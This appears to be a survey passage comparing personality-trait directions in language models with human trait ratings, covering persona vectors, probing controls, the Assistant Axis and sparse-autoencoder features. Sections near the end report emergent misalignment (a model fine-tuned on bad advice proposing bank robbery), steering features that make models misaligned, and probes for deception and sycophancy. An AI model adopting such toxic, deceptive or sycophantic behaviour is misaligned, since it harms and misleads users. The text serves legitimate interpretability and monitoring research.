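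Geometry explains part of this off-target effect. In a hypothetical case, the directions for beautiful and kind have a cosine of 0.3, and an embedding of length 1 starts at right angles to both. After the shift toward beautiful and the rescaling, the embedding has a cosine of 0.33 with beautiful and 0.10 with kind, so it has moved almost a third as far toward kind as toward beautiful.

The models' answers followed the arithmetic, which wasn't guaranteed because many layers of computation lie between the embedding and the reply. Across pairs of scales, the off-target effect grew with the cosine between the two directions. The effects were largest in the smallest Gemma model, averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs, and were still clear in the two larger ones.

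The winter experiment suggests that, at least for these scales, the off-target effects of steering follow a pattern. They mostly involve properties that people associate with each other, and an engineer can estimate them from the cosines before she intervenes. Engineers often attribute off-target effects to chance instead, because a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Some unrelated features therefore overlap a little, and steering one disturbs others more or less at random.

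This also means that a match of relations can work against a match under intervention. The more faithfully a model reproduces the human association between beautiful and kind, the harder it is to change one without the other. But an association across words need not hold in each individual case. A designer can make a waiting room more beautiful without making the staff kinder, and a user who asks for warmer replies may not want any other quality to change.

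The experiment tests only what the model says about winter, so it doesn't show how the model treats people. A chatbot can write a cruel reply without using the word "cruel" or its synonyms, so moving those words in the embedding space won't necessarily change its behavior. The directions also come from the input embeddings, which represent words before the model has combined them into sentences. To study behavior, researchers have to take directions from a model's activations while it reads or writes about someone acting in a certain way.

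### Personality structure recovered from text

Before that, Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, had tried to recover the structure of human personality from DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that can fill in missing words. They wrote a sentence in which the speaker's friends describe the speaker's personality with three adjectives, one given, such as "kind", and two left blank. They averaged the model's activations at the two blanks and used the result, a list of 1,024 numbers, to represent the given adjective. They did this for 435 adjectives and correlated the lists.

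The model uses the rest of the sentence to determine which sense of a word applies. "Cold" has only one embedding for both weather and people, but in this sentence its closest neighbors were "aloof", "detached" and "unfriendly".

For comparison, Cutler and Condon used 899 descriptions in which people rated themselves or their peers on the same adjectives. Three quarters of the 94,395 correlations between pairs of words had the same sign in both datasets. Most mismatches involved pairs that were nearly uncorrelated in the human ratings. The first three components matched with Tucker's phi values of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so only the first passed the 0.85 threshold. These components resemble agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, the three factors that De Raad's group found to replicate across languages.

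Neuroticism and intellect, the other two of the Big Five, did not appear as separate components in DeBERTa or in any of 17 other models. This differs from the English ratings that produced the Big Five, but it matches the wider set of languages fairly well, since those two factors are also the least stable there.

The largest component looks more like general approval of a person than warmth, since "sincere" had a loading of 0.81 on it, "kind" 0.78 and "intelligent" 0.77. Locating "warm but dishonest" in this model would require looking beyond that component, as in most of the human data.

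The researchers tried a number of models and sentences before settling on these, which could have favored a familiar result, so they also tested alternatives. Seven of eight differently worded sentences gave much the same three components. The choice of model made more difference. A model trained to detect toxic comments yielded only one component. When Cutler and Condon gave a multilingual model the adjectives in both English and Spanish, the largest component separated the two languages, which shows that a model's largest component can be unrelated to the traits the words describe.

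They think the agreement shows that people's ratings of personality mostly reflect the meanings of words. This is hard to confirm because DeBERTa learned those words partly from descriptions of people, which also reflect the writers' beliefs about which traits go together.

### Questionnaires and word associations

Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, used regression instead of antonyms to find directions. He took ratings of 13,915 English words for valence, arousal and dominance, which are close relatives of evaluation, activity and potency, and fitted the direction in GloVe space that best predicted each one. The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.58 for arousal and 0.67 for dominance. He then placed 27 emotions on these directions, using Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. The emotions' positions on dominance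 and valence correlated at 0.96, so dominance added very little beyond valence. Potency was also the dimension that did not appear clearly in Gemma's embeddings.

To place the Big Five in the same space, Plisiecki used the wording of 300 questionnaire items and the answers of 307,313 people. For each trait, he looked for a direction that predicted how strongly an item correlated with the trait score. The results made sense for conscientiousness, which was high in valence and dominance, and for extraversion, which was high in arousal. He found no statistically reliable direction for agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth. A likely reason is that its items mix friendly words with words about other people's suffering, and a method based on word vectors picks up the suffering even when the item describes sympathy for it. Plisiecki therefore describes his directions as measures of the questionnaire's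 language, not of the traits themselves.

Researchers have also compared what models say about words with the models' activations (hidden states). In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two tasks with 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it gave five words that it associated with the noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses. The correlation between this similarity and similarity in the model's activations was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

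A model's answers are a limited guide to its internal map, and how researchers ask the questions makes a large difference. The average map from the other seven models was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.74, so the models have apparently learned much the same relations between nouns. The internal map also depends on how researchers measure it. It agreed best with the forced-choice answers about 30 percent of the way through the layers when the prompt focused on the noun, but about 72 percent of the way through when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over 50 ordinary sentences.

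That study had no human participants, but *Cat, Rat, Meow* compared 32 models with people's similarity judgements about sets of three words. Even small models' internal representations could agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Models can therefore capture general similarity between words, but the qualities people care about in one another may be harder to capture.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 Mandarin speakers and five models rate 766 words on ten dimensions. They then used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller. Both sets of ratings helped, but the two differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are all well behind today's best. The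 larger ones were closer to people, so the gap may have narrowed since.

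## Trait directions in models compared with human ratings

Researchers find directions for behavior by recording a model's activations while it acts in a certain way. Runjin Chen and four colleagues largely automated this process in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and many later studies of trait directions use their method.

### From instructions to a direction

The procedure starts with little more than a trait's name. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applied it to a small Llama model, describes the steps for traits such as empathy:

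1. A second language model writes five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair encourages empathy and the other discourages it. The researchers also need questions that give empathy a chance to show.
2. The model under study answers the questions under every instruction. In this case it gave 400 answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the encouraged answers that score above 50 and the discouraged ones that score below 50.
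4. They average the activations over all the tokens in each answer, then over all the answers of each kind.
5. They subtract the average for the discouraged answers from the average for the encouraged ones.

The filter is needed because models don't always follow the instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) also drops answers that the judge rates as incoherent. Averaging over the answer rather than the instruction makes the direction less likely to reflect only which trait word was in the prompt.

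Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, not just the trait. If the empathetic answers are also longer or use simpler words, the direction will partly represent length or simplicity.

Chen's group extracted seven directions, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Steering along them changed the model's behavior, but Beckmann and Butlin point out that the directions were not cleanly independent, since they shifted together when the researchers trained the model further. Others have since applied the method to much longer lists of traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) includes faults that matter in a therapist, such as premature reassurance. Neither list comes with human ratings of the same traits, which are needed to compare models with people.

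### The same traits on both sides

Geng and colleagues took human ratings from a public quiz website, where 3.4 million anonymous raters had given 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 fictional characters on 499 scales. The researchers dropped scales about looks, occupations and the like. They kept each remaining scale only if at least ten characters averaged 30 or below and at least ten averaged 70 or above, which left 414 scales and 2,000 characters. A typical character had 26 ratings on each scale.

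Each volunteer rated only about 20 random pairings of a character and a scale, so two ratings of the same character on different traits usually came from different people. A rater who scores favorites highly on everything therefore has little effect on the correlations, but an impression shared by most fans would still affect them. The result is very reliable, since the two tables of trait correlations agreed at 0.998 when Geng and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves.

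For the model, the researchers changed Chen's method in two ways. They contrasted the two ends of a scale, such as joyful and miserable, and gave the model a character to play. One prompt told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. For each end of a scale, they picked the five characters people had rated closest to it.

The model then described what it would do in ten everyday situations, which a second language model had written for the scale. A third model had checked that the situations didn't mention the trait or make one reaction the obvious choice. The model gave three answers per character and situation, for a total of 150 at each end of a scale. The judge kept only answers that scored below 30 or above 70. The researchers dropped scales with fewer than ten usable answers at either end and computed directions for the remaining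 385 scales at layer 20 of the model's 28.

The judge was a fairly rough filter. Four people read 100 of the answers without knowing which trait the model was meant to show. They rated 79 percent of the answers the judge had kept as showing the intended end of the scale, 15 percent as unclear and 6 percent as showing the opposite end. Such mistakes add noise to a direction and probably make its match with human ratings look weaker than it is. Scales with a cleaner separation according to the judge matched human ratings better, though the correlation was only 0.31.

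### How closely the relations agree

The Mantel correlation between the two tables was 0.765. None of 10,000 shuffles of the trait labels produced a value close to that, and the typical shuffled value was within about 0.004 of zero. So the same traits tend to go together or oppose each other in people's ratings and in Qwen's activations. But the tables share only about 59 percent of their variance, and noise in the human table can't explain the rest because that table is almost perfectly reliable. Either Qwen relates some traits differently or the directions measure them poorly.

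Near-synonyms could have inflated the result. A model that has learned that "kind" and "nurturing" mean similar things will match human ratings on that pair, even if it hasn't learned how kindness relates to courage. Geng and colleagues therefore linked all scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, and removed every pair of scales within the same linked group. Removing these pairs, about a fifth of the total, lowered the statistic to 0.708, so most of the agreement involves traits that people tell apart.

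The researchers also compared each trait's correlations with all the others across the two tables. The median agreement was 0.80. Agreement was highest for empath–psychopath, mad–glad and bitter–sweet, at about 0.92. It was lowest for activist–nonpartisan, at −0.14, and near zero for aloof–obsessed and insider–outsider.

Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to scales that carry little reliable human signal. That is plausible for Coke–Pepsi (0.10) but less convincing for leisurely–hurried (0.15), because "leisurely" and "hurried" are ordinary words for behavior and every scale had to have characters near both ends. Some failures may come from the model, since it is hard to act out a contrast such as aloof–obsessed, whose ends are not really opposites.

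Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison of word embeddings with survey ratings is a useful benchmark. They found a match of 0.82 across 28 scales without having a model act anything out. They used different and far fewer scales, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which method is better. But a match this close evidently doesn't require a model to represent anything about behavior beyond what the words for it have in common.

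### The main axes on each side

Principal component analysis of the 385 directions gave two large components, which accounted for 37 percent and 22 percent of the variance. The third accounted for less than 10 percent. Geng and colleagues interpret the first two as intellectual competence and social warmth, and compare them with the two axes of Rosenberg's map of trait words.

The character ratings allow a closer comparison because they use nearly the same scales. *Ousiometrics* (2021) describes an analysis of these ratings by a closely related method, and *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same axes. The first three axes account for 24.4, 20.4 and 14.6 percent of the variance.

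| Axis | People's ratings of characters | Directions in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| First | lazy–diligent, quitter–persistent, unambitious–driven, incompetent–competent | factual–exaggerating, knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise |
| Second | nice–naughty, forgiving–vengeful, humble–arrogant, kind–cruel | warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, joyful–miserable, forgiving–vengeful |
| Third | scheduled–spontaneous, serious–playful, humorless–funny | under 10 percent of the variance |

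The first two axes from human ratings and from Qwen's activations are similar and come in the same order, but their content differs. People's first axis is mostly about drive and capability, whereas Qwen's is more about knowledge and precision, and includes the size of a character's vocabulary. This may be a side effect of the method, because the activations come from written answers, and careful and careless characters write differently even when they do similar things.

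The second axis differs too. In the human ratings it emphasizes morality, with humble, altruistic and pure at one end. In Qwen it also includes mood, with joyful, sunny and cheery on the same side as kind. Some of that liveliness appears on the third axis of the human ratings, which has no equally large counterpart in Qwen.

These comparisons rely on inspecting lists of the strongest traits on each axis. Computing a coefficient such as Tucker's phi before and after rotation would show how closely the axes agree and whether rotation improves the agreement. Rotation could matter because the first two axes in human ratings are close in size. According to *Ousiometrics*, the contrast between villainous and heroic runs diagonally between them, so a modest change in the data could in principle turn the largest axis toward a simple evaluation of good versus bad.

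Two components also leave much of the variance unexplained. Qwen's directions need 21 components to reach 90 percent, while *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) reports that the first six axes of the human ratings explain 74.6 percent. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every direction, the Mantel statistic fell only to 0.614, so the agreement about which traits go together doesn't depend on the competence axis alone.

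Among the strongest scales in Qwen, factual–exaggerating is the most relevant to the user who finds a chatbot "warm but dishonest". It belongs to the first component, separate from warm–cold, much as "dishonest" was far from "cold" on the Princeton freshmen's map. But being factual is only part of honesty, because someone can mislead people without saying anything false.

### Did the characters' names create the match?

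The prompts contained information from the human ratings. If people rate the same few characters as the kindest and the gentlest, the prompts for "kind" and "gentle" will name the same characters. The model's activations will then be similar because it is playing the same characters, and the two directions would be close together even if the model had not learned that kindness and gentleness are related.

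The 385 scales had 3,850 places for characters, filled by only 877 different characters, so each appeared more than four times on average. Geng and colleagues showed that the directions don't just reflect particular individuals. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. But two characters whom people rate as very kind probably resemble each other in many other ways, so a kindness direction could still reflect those other similarities.

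A more direct test dropped the names. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 scales for which all three worked:

| Prompt | Mantel statistic |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

The tables share about 40 percent of their variance when the prompt names neither the character nor the trait, compared with 60 percent when it names both. Most of the match remains without the names, but the correlation of 0.635 is a fairer estimate of what the model contributes by itself. Naming only the character worked better than naming only the trait, as expected if the names lead the model to draw on the human ratings. A character may also simply help the model give a more vivid performance. The trait-only prompts produced enough usable answers for just 255 of 402 scales, so the comparison leaves out many traits, including some whose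 harmful end the model would not act out.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the same characters for both ends of every scale, such as a kind Hermione Granger and a cruel one. Subtracting one end from the other would then remove most of what the names contribute.

Even a trait-only match could mostly reflect how people use trait words, since the systematic distortion hypothesis applies to ratings of half-remembered characters too.

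### Reading characters from their lines

If the directions capture more than the style of Qwen's own answers, they should also work on text that someone else wrote. Geng and colleagues collected quotations from 256 characters who were not in the prompts, each with at least 300 words of dialogue. They averaged the model's activations over each character's lines and correlated the result with each direction. This gave every character a profile of 385 numbers to compare with the human ratings.

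The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.328, and it was positive for 95 percent of the characters. The median rose to 0.403 on the 195 scales that had matched best in the main comparison. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* had an especially high correlation on those scales, at 0.77. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so the method can't have worked by detecting them.

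The profiles matched human ratings poorly for characters whose way of speaking misrepresents them. Little John's blunt lines gave him a cold and selfish profile, but people rate him as warm. The correlation between his profile and the human ratings was −0.51. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious. This seriously limits the method's use for monitoring chatbots, because a deceptive chatbot would presumably sound better than it is.

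The positive results may come partly from a profile that all the characters share. Activations for any two passages have a lot in common, and the calculation doesn't subtract the common part, so every character's profile is partly the same. If people also see most of these characters as fairly capable and determined, the shared part would agree with most of the ratings. Geng and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the trait labels, but this can't rule out the shared profile as an explanation, because shuffling also removes its agreement with the ratings. A stricter test would check whether a character's lines fit that character's ratings better than they fit another character's ratings.

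The model may also recognize famous lines. These characters were new to the experiment, but Qwen's training data probably included text about many of them. The model's activations could reflect what people have written about Michael Corleone as much as how he talks. Dialogue from unpublished scripts would avoid this problem.

### One model and one pool of raters

All these results come from one model with seven billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards. Geng and colleagues expect other systems trained on human language to learn the same main axes, but they did not test any others.

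Prama and colleagues studied more models, but examined only their answers, not their activations. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 scales from the same website, one scale at a time. The self-ratings of closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely followed the human pattern, in that traits that go together in fictional characters also went together in the self-ratings. Those of open models, including Qwen 2.5-7B, were noisier and sometimes contradictory. Qwen can evidently have a fairly human arrangement of traits in its activations and still describe itself inconsistently. Some of that inconsistency may be chance, since each rating was generated separately with some randomness.

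Prama and colleagues don't treat the self-ratings as measurements of character either. A model that rates itself as precise may still make things up, and one that rates itself as kind may just flatter its users.

The human ratings are also limited, because Geng and colleagues did not compare raters from different countries. They describe the structure of trait impressions as highly consistent across cultures, but the lexical studies support that claim for two or perhaps three broad factors, not for the relations among 385 scales. Models could therefore match the ratings of this website's visitors closely but match ratings from elsewhere less well. We won't know how much less until people in other countries rate characters they know.

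### What a successful probe can show

Geng and colleagues used their directions as probes when they applied them to dialogue, and researchers have long argued about what a probe's success means. One worry is that the probe learned the task itself and relied little on the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorizing words, because the labels have no basis in the language.

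A linear probe got 97.2 percent right on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random labels. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

The same problem arises with personality. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Frising and Balcells fitted directions for the Big Five to the scores of 406 fictional characters. A linear probe can fit almost any 406 scores, so only its performance on new characters is informative. The scores also came from the model's own answers to a questionnaire, so a probe that predicts them shows what the model would answer about a character, which may differ from what people think. Geng's directions are less prone to both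 problems because the researchers computed them by subtraction instead of fitting them to the human scores.

A control is useful only if it includes the shortcut that a probe might take. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels for words create an unnatural task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label under Hewitt and Liang's scheme. Recent studies adapt the control to the task being probed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a step's position in a chain of reasoning helped to predict success, so the researchers gave each position a random label and measured how much better the real probe did. For fictional characters, the story would be an obvious shortcut, because characters from one story share names, places and a style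 of speech. A control could give all the characters in a story the same random warmth score.

A probe can pass every such control and still read information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. To close brackets correctly, a model has to track which one it opened last. Probes could read this from the activations, along with nesting depth and the distance between brackets. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's access to the last open bracket ruined it.

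*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in ordinary language models. It looked for relations such as the one between a category and its members. In Qwen3 14B, a newer relative of Geng's model, these relations were often easy to read from the activations, but changing the activations along the same directions had little effect on the next word.

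A property that probes can read may also be a very small part of what a model represents. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes could identify the speaker from the upper layers of a speech model, although speaker identity accounted for hardly any of the variation in those layers. Similarly, Geng's two components explain 59 percent of the variation among 385 trait directions that the researchers chose to compute, but this doesn't mean that warmth and competence are the main things that vary in Qwen's activations.

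Removing a direction is one way to test whether a model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with this approach, in which researchers locate a property with a probe, delete its direction and measure the change in performance. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) includes a causal test in its search for traits. It identifies internal features that differ between contrasting behaviors in the same situation, then keeps only those that change the relevant trait in the model's answers when researchers intervene on them. Applying this filter to Geng's 385 directions would show whether the directions that affect behavior are also the ones that match human ratings.

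### Scoring the Big Five from activations

Some researchers use trait directions to measure a model's personality. The usual alternative is a questionnaire, but small changes in wording can change the model's answers a lot. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by locating the model's ordinary behavior between two extremes.

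For extraversion, they prompt the model to be outgoing, then to be reserved, and have a judge score both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They also record activations under a neutral prompt. The question is how far along the line from reserved to outgoing the neutral activations fall:

c = (μ⁰ − μ⁻) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|²

score = s⁻ + c(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here μ⁺, μ⁻ and μ⁰ are the average activations for outgoing, reserved and neutral answers, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the judge's average scores for the outgoing and reserved answers. If reserved answers score 10, outgoing answers score 90, and the neutral activations lie 40 percent of the way from reserved to outgoing, the model's extraversion score is 42.

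Ma and colleagues repeated each method with ten sets of differently worded prompts. Their scores varied much less than the others did, as these results for extraversion show:

| Method | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Judge's score for open answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Activations | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

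The gain in stability doesn't make the scores correct. The methods give each model different extraversion scores, and even rank the two models in different orders. The study has no ratings from people who had talked with both models, which would help to show which method is more accurate.

The calculation also keeps only the part of the neutral activations that lies along the line between the extremes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ordinary behavior may not lie on that line. For example, it could be polite and impersonal without being outgoing or reserved, and the formula would still place it somewhere between the two. They also accept that the five directions can overlap, although part of their mathematical argument assumes they are at right angles.

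A more basic problem with the comparison to people is that the researchers chose the five traits in advance. The formula returns five scores for any model, even if its traits fall into two groups or twenty. Geng used 385 scales that were not selected to produce the Big Five, and found two large components in Qwen.

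## Directions found without starting from human trait scales

Every comparison so far has started from words that people chose. A model's behavior may also vary in ways that no list of human traits includes. To find these, researchers can record a model behaving in many different ways, use a statistical method to identify the axes of variation, and then ask whether people have words for them.

### The main axes among 275 roles

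In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and four colleagues started from roles instead of traits. They used a language model to help list 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played each role while answering 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each role instruction had five versions, which made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model separated the answers that fully played the role from those that partly played it while still identifying as an AI, and discarded the rest.

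Lu's group averaged the activations for each role, separately for full and partial performances, then subtracted the average over all roles and ran a principal component analysis. It took 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. By comparison, six components explained about 75 percent of the variance in people's ratings of fictional characters. The role components explained much less of the variance in everyday use, only 19 to 34 percent in activations from 18,777 replies to prompts from a public collection of chats. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and wording.

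The table lists some of the roles at the two ends of each component.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, bard / engineer | bohemian, trickster / evaluator, reviewer | ghost, leviathan / tutor, consultant |
| Second | amateur / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur |
| Third | philosopher / tutor, instructor | caregiver, healer / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

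The first component runs from fantastical or wayward characters to roles that resemble an AI assistant's usual work. It is nearly the same in all three models, since the roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' ordinary assistant manner lies very close to one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others.

Agreement between the models drops after the first component. The second component correlates at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's is different. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and neither closely resembles Gemma's. Lu's group named the components after the roles at each end, and put question marks after all their names for the third, such as "passionate–robotic?".

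To get a direction for steering, Lu's group subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. This direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, lies close to the first component. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that assign them a harmful persona. The group also tried a gentler intervention, which corrects the activation only when it falls below its usual level on the axis. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

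The axis therefore affects behavior that matters to users, although no standard personality questionnaire measures it. The models also moved along it without being steered. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature.

### Why warmth and competence do not come first

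The list of roles explains part of the difference from human ratings. Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, resemblance to an assistant (horizontal) and warmth (vertical). Consultant is at (4, −1), tutor at (4, 1), ghost at (−4, −1) and bard at (−4, 1). The first component is horizontal and accounts for 94 percent of the variance. If we drop ghost and bard and subtract the new average, consultant moves to (0, −1) and tutor to (0, 1). All the remaining variation is in warmth, although the model hasn't changed. Something similar happened in the study of mind perception that included God and a frog, where the main axis was how much a character can feel.

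Averaging full and partial performances separately probably added to the effect. The analysis of Qwen used 463 averages from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles supplied two, one for performances in which the model called itself an AI and one for those in which it did not. The researchers had good reason to separate them, but doing so guaranteed that the averages would vary a lot in how closely they resembled an assistant.

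Lu's group also ran the analysis on 240 traits. They found each trait's direction by contrasting answers that showed the trait with answers that suppressed it. A role's average uses only that role's answers, so it also reflects vocabulary, subject matter and anything else that distinguishes a pirate's answers from a consultant's. The trait contrast removes much of this variation.

The result was more consistent. It took four components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen and seven in Llama, and each of the first three correlated at 0.70 or higher between every pair of models. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter. Both versions have much in common with social self-regulation, the nine-language factor that puts respectful, responsible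 and kind opposite selfish. The third component matches human ratings less well. In Qwen and Llama, it puts empathetic and forgiving opposite erudite and specialized, so warmth and expertise are opposite ends of one axis rather than two separate axes. These comparisons with human ratings are based on word lists, and nobody has yet calculated a coefficient for them.

Geng and colleagues also used two-sided contrasts and found axes closer to competence and warmth, probably because their model played a character at both ends of every scale. Subtracting one end from the other therefore removed the difference between playing a character and being an assistant. In Lu's trait analysis, a model told not to be flippant probably answers much as it normally would, so the direction for flippant points away from the assistant and the results still include that difference.

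Lu's group suspect that models learn these axes from ordinary text, before assistant training. They repeated the role analysis on the base version of Gemma, which lacks that training, and its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. However, they ran the base model on answers that the assistant version had written. The test shows that the base model represents the differences between those answers, but its own writing might vary along other dimensions.

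Steering gave better evidence. When Lu's group added the Assistant Axis to base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive or professional work such as counseling, and more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that the axis builds on structure already present in the base models. If so, the first axis includes warmth, mixed with professionalism and, after assistant training, with being an AI.

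### Features of misbehavior

Component analysis looks for a few axes on which every text has a value. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a huge number of directions, only a few of which are active in any one text. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation h from as few directions as possible:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and nearly all the f values are zero. A direction together with its value is called a feature. The directions need not be at right angles, so related features can overlap. Training uses no trait words. People name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

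OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had coined the term after finding that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training the model on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

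The phrase "wrong advice about cars" describes the training but gives little hint that the model will become generally malicious, so Wang and colleagues compared the model's features before and after retraining. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become more active on a set of test questions, then steered the model with each. Ten stood out for producing malicious answers. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Six of the other nine relate at least loosely to sarcasm. Steering toward the toxic persona feature made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehavior in the retrained models.

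These names are all ordinary English, but few people would have listed sarcasm among the traits that might explain why a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank. The features also separate kinds of bad behavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts without increasing factual errors, whereas a satire feature could increase errors. GPT-4o's features therefore partly match the distinction people make between a nasty chatbot and an unreliable one.

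Human categories partly shaped the search, because the researchers selected the ten features by their effect on a misalignment score they had defined themselves. When they instead ranked features by how much each one changed on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

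The weakened assistant features are consistent with Lu's first component, which was found by a different method. The labels call for some caution, though, because steering with OpenAI's toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and a feature that responds to theatrical villains might not respond to a polite fraudster.

### Probes built on persona components

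If a model's own axes capture behavior better than researchers' examples do, probes that use those axes should work better on new material. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested this on two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For deception, the model played eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. Component analysis of the average activations separated the two groups along the first component, and the ordinary assistant lay near the honest group.

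They then trained two kinds of probes for deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), one using the full activation and the other using only its position on the first three persona components. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on others. The component probes did better on most pairs of different datasets, especially where the full-activation probes had done badly, but they sometimes did worse on new examples from the training dataset. This tradeoff is reasonable for monitoring a chatbot, since its conversations won't resemble a single training set.

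The researchers chose the personas because they were deceptive or sycophantic, so the components still depend on named traits. The result therefore doesn't show that unnamed axes are better than named traits. The evidence for sycophancy is also thin, because each test set had only 22 to 40 examples.

The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The word "sycophancy" may therefore cover two things that the model represents separately. But three of the datasets came from the same benchmark, so the split could also reflect how people wrote the examples. Mahadik and Skapars do not settle which explanation is right.

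### Chess concepts without names

Chess offers a cleaner case of concepts that people might lack, because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in its activations. AlphaZero considers many continuations of a position and settles on one. If it prefers that line because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along the line than along the rejected ones. The researchers therefore searched for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

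v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same step on a rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Most such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier version of the network on positions that exemplified a concept, and kept the concept only if this training helped with new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped any concept that activations from human games could explain just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could.

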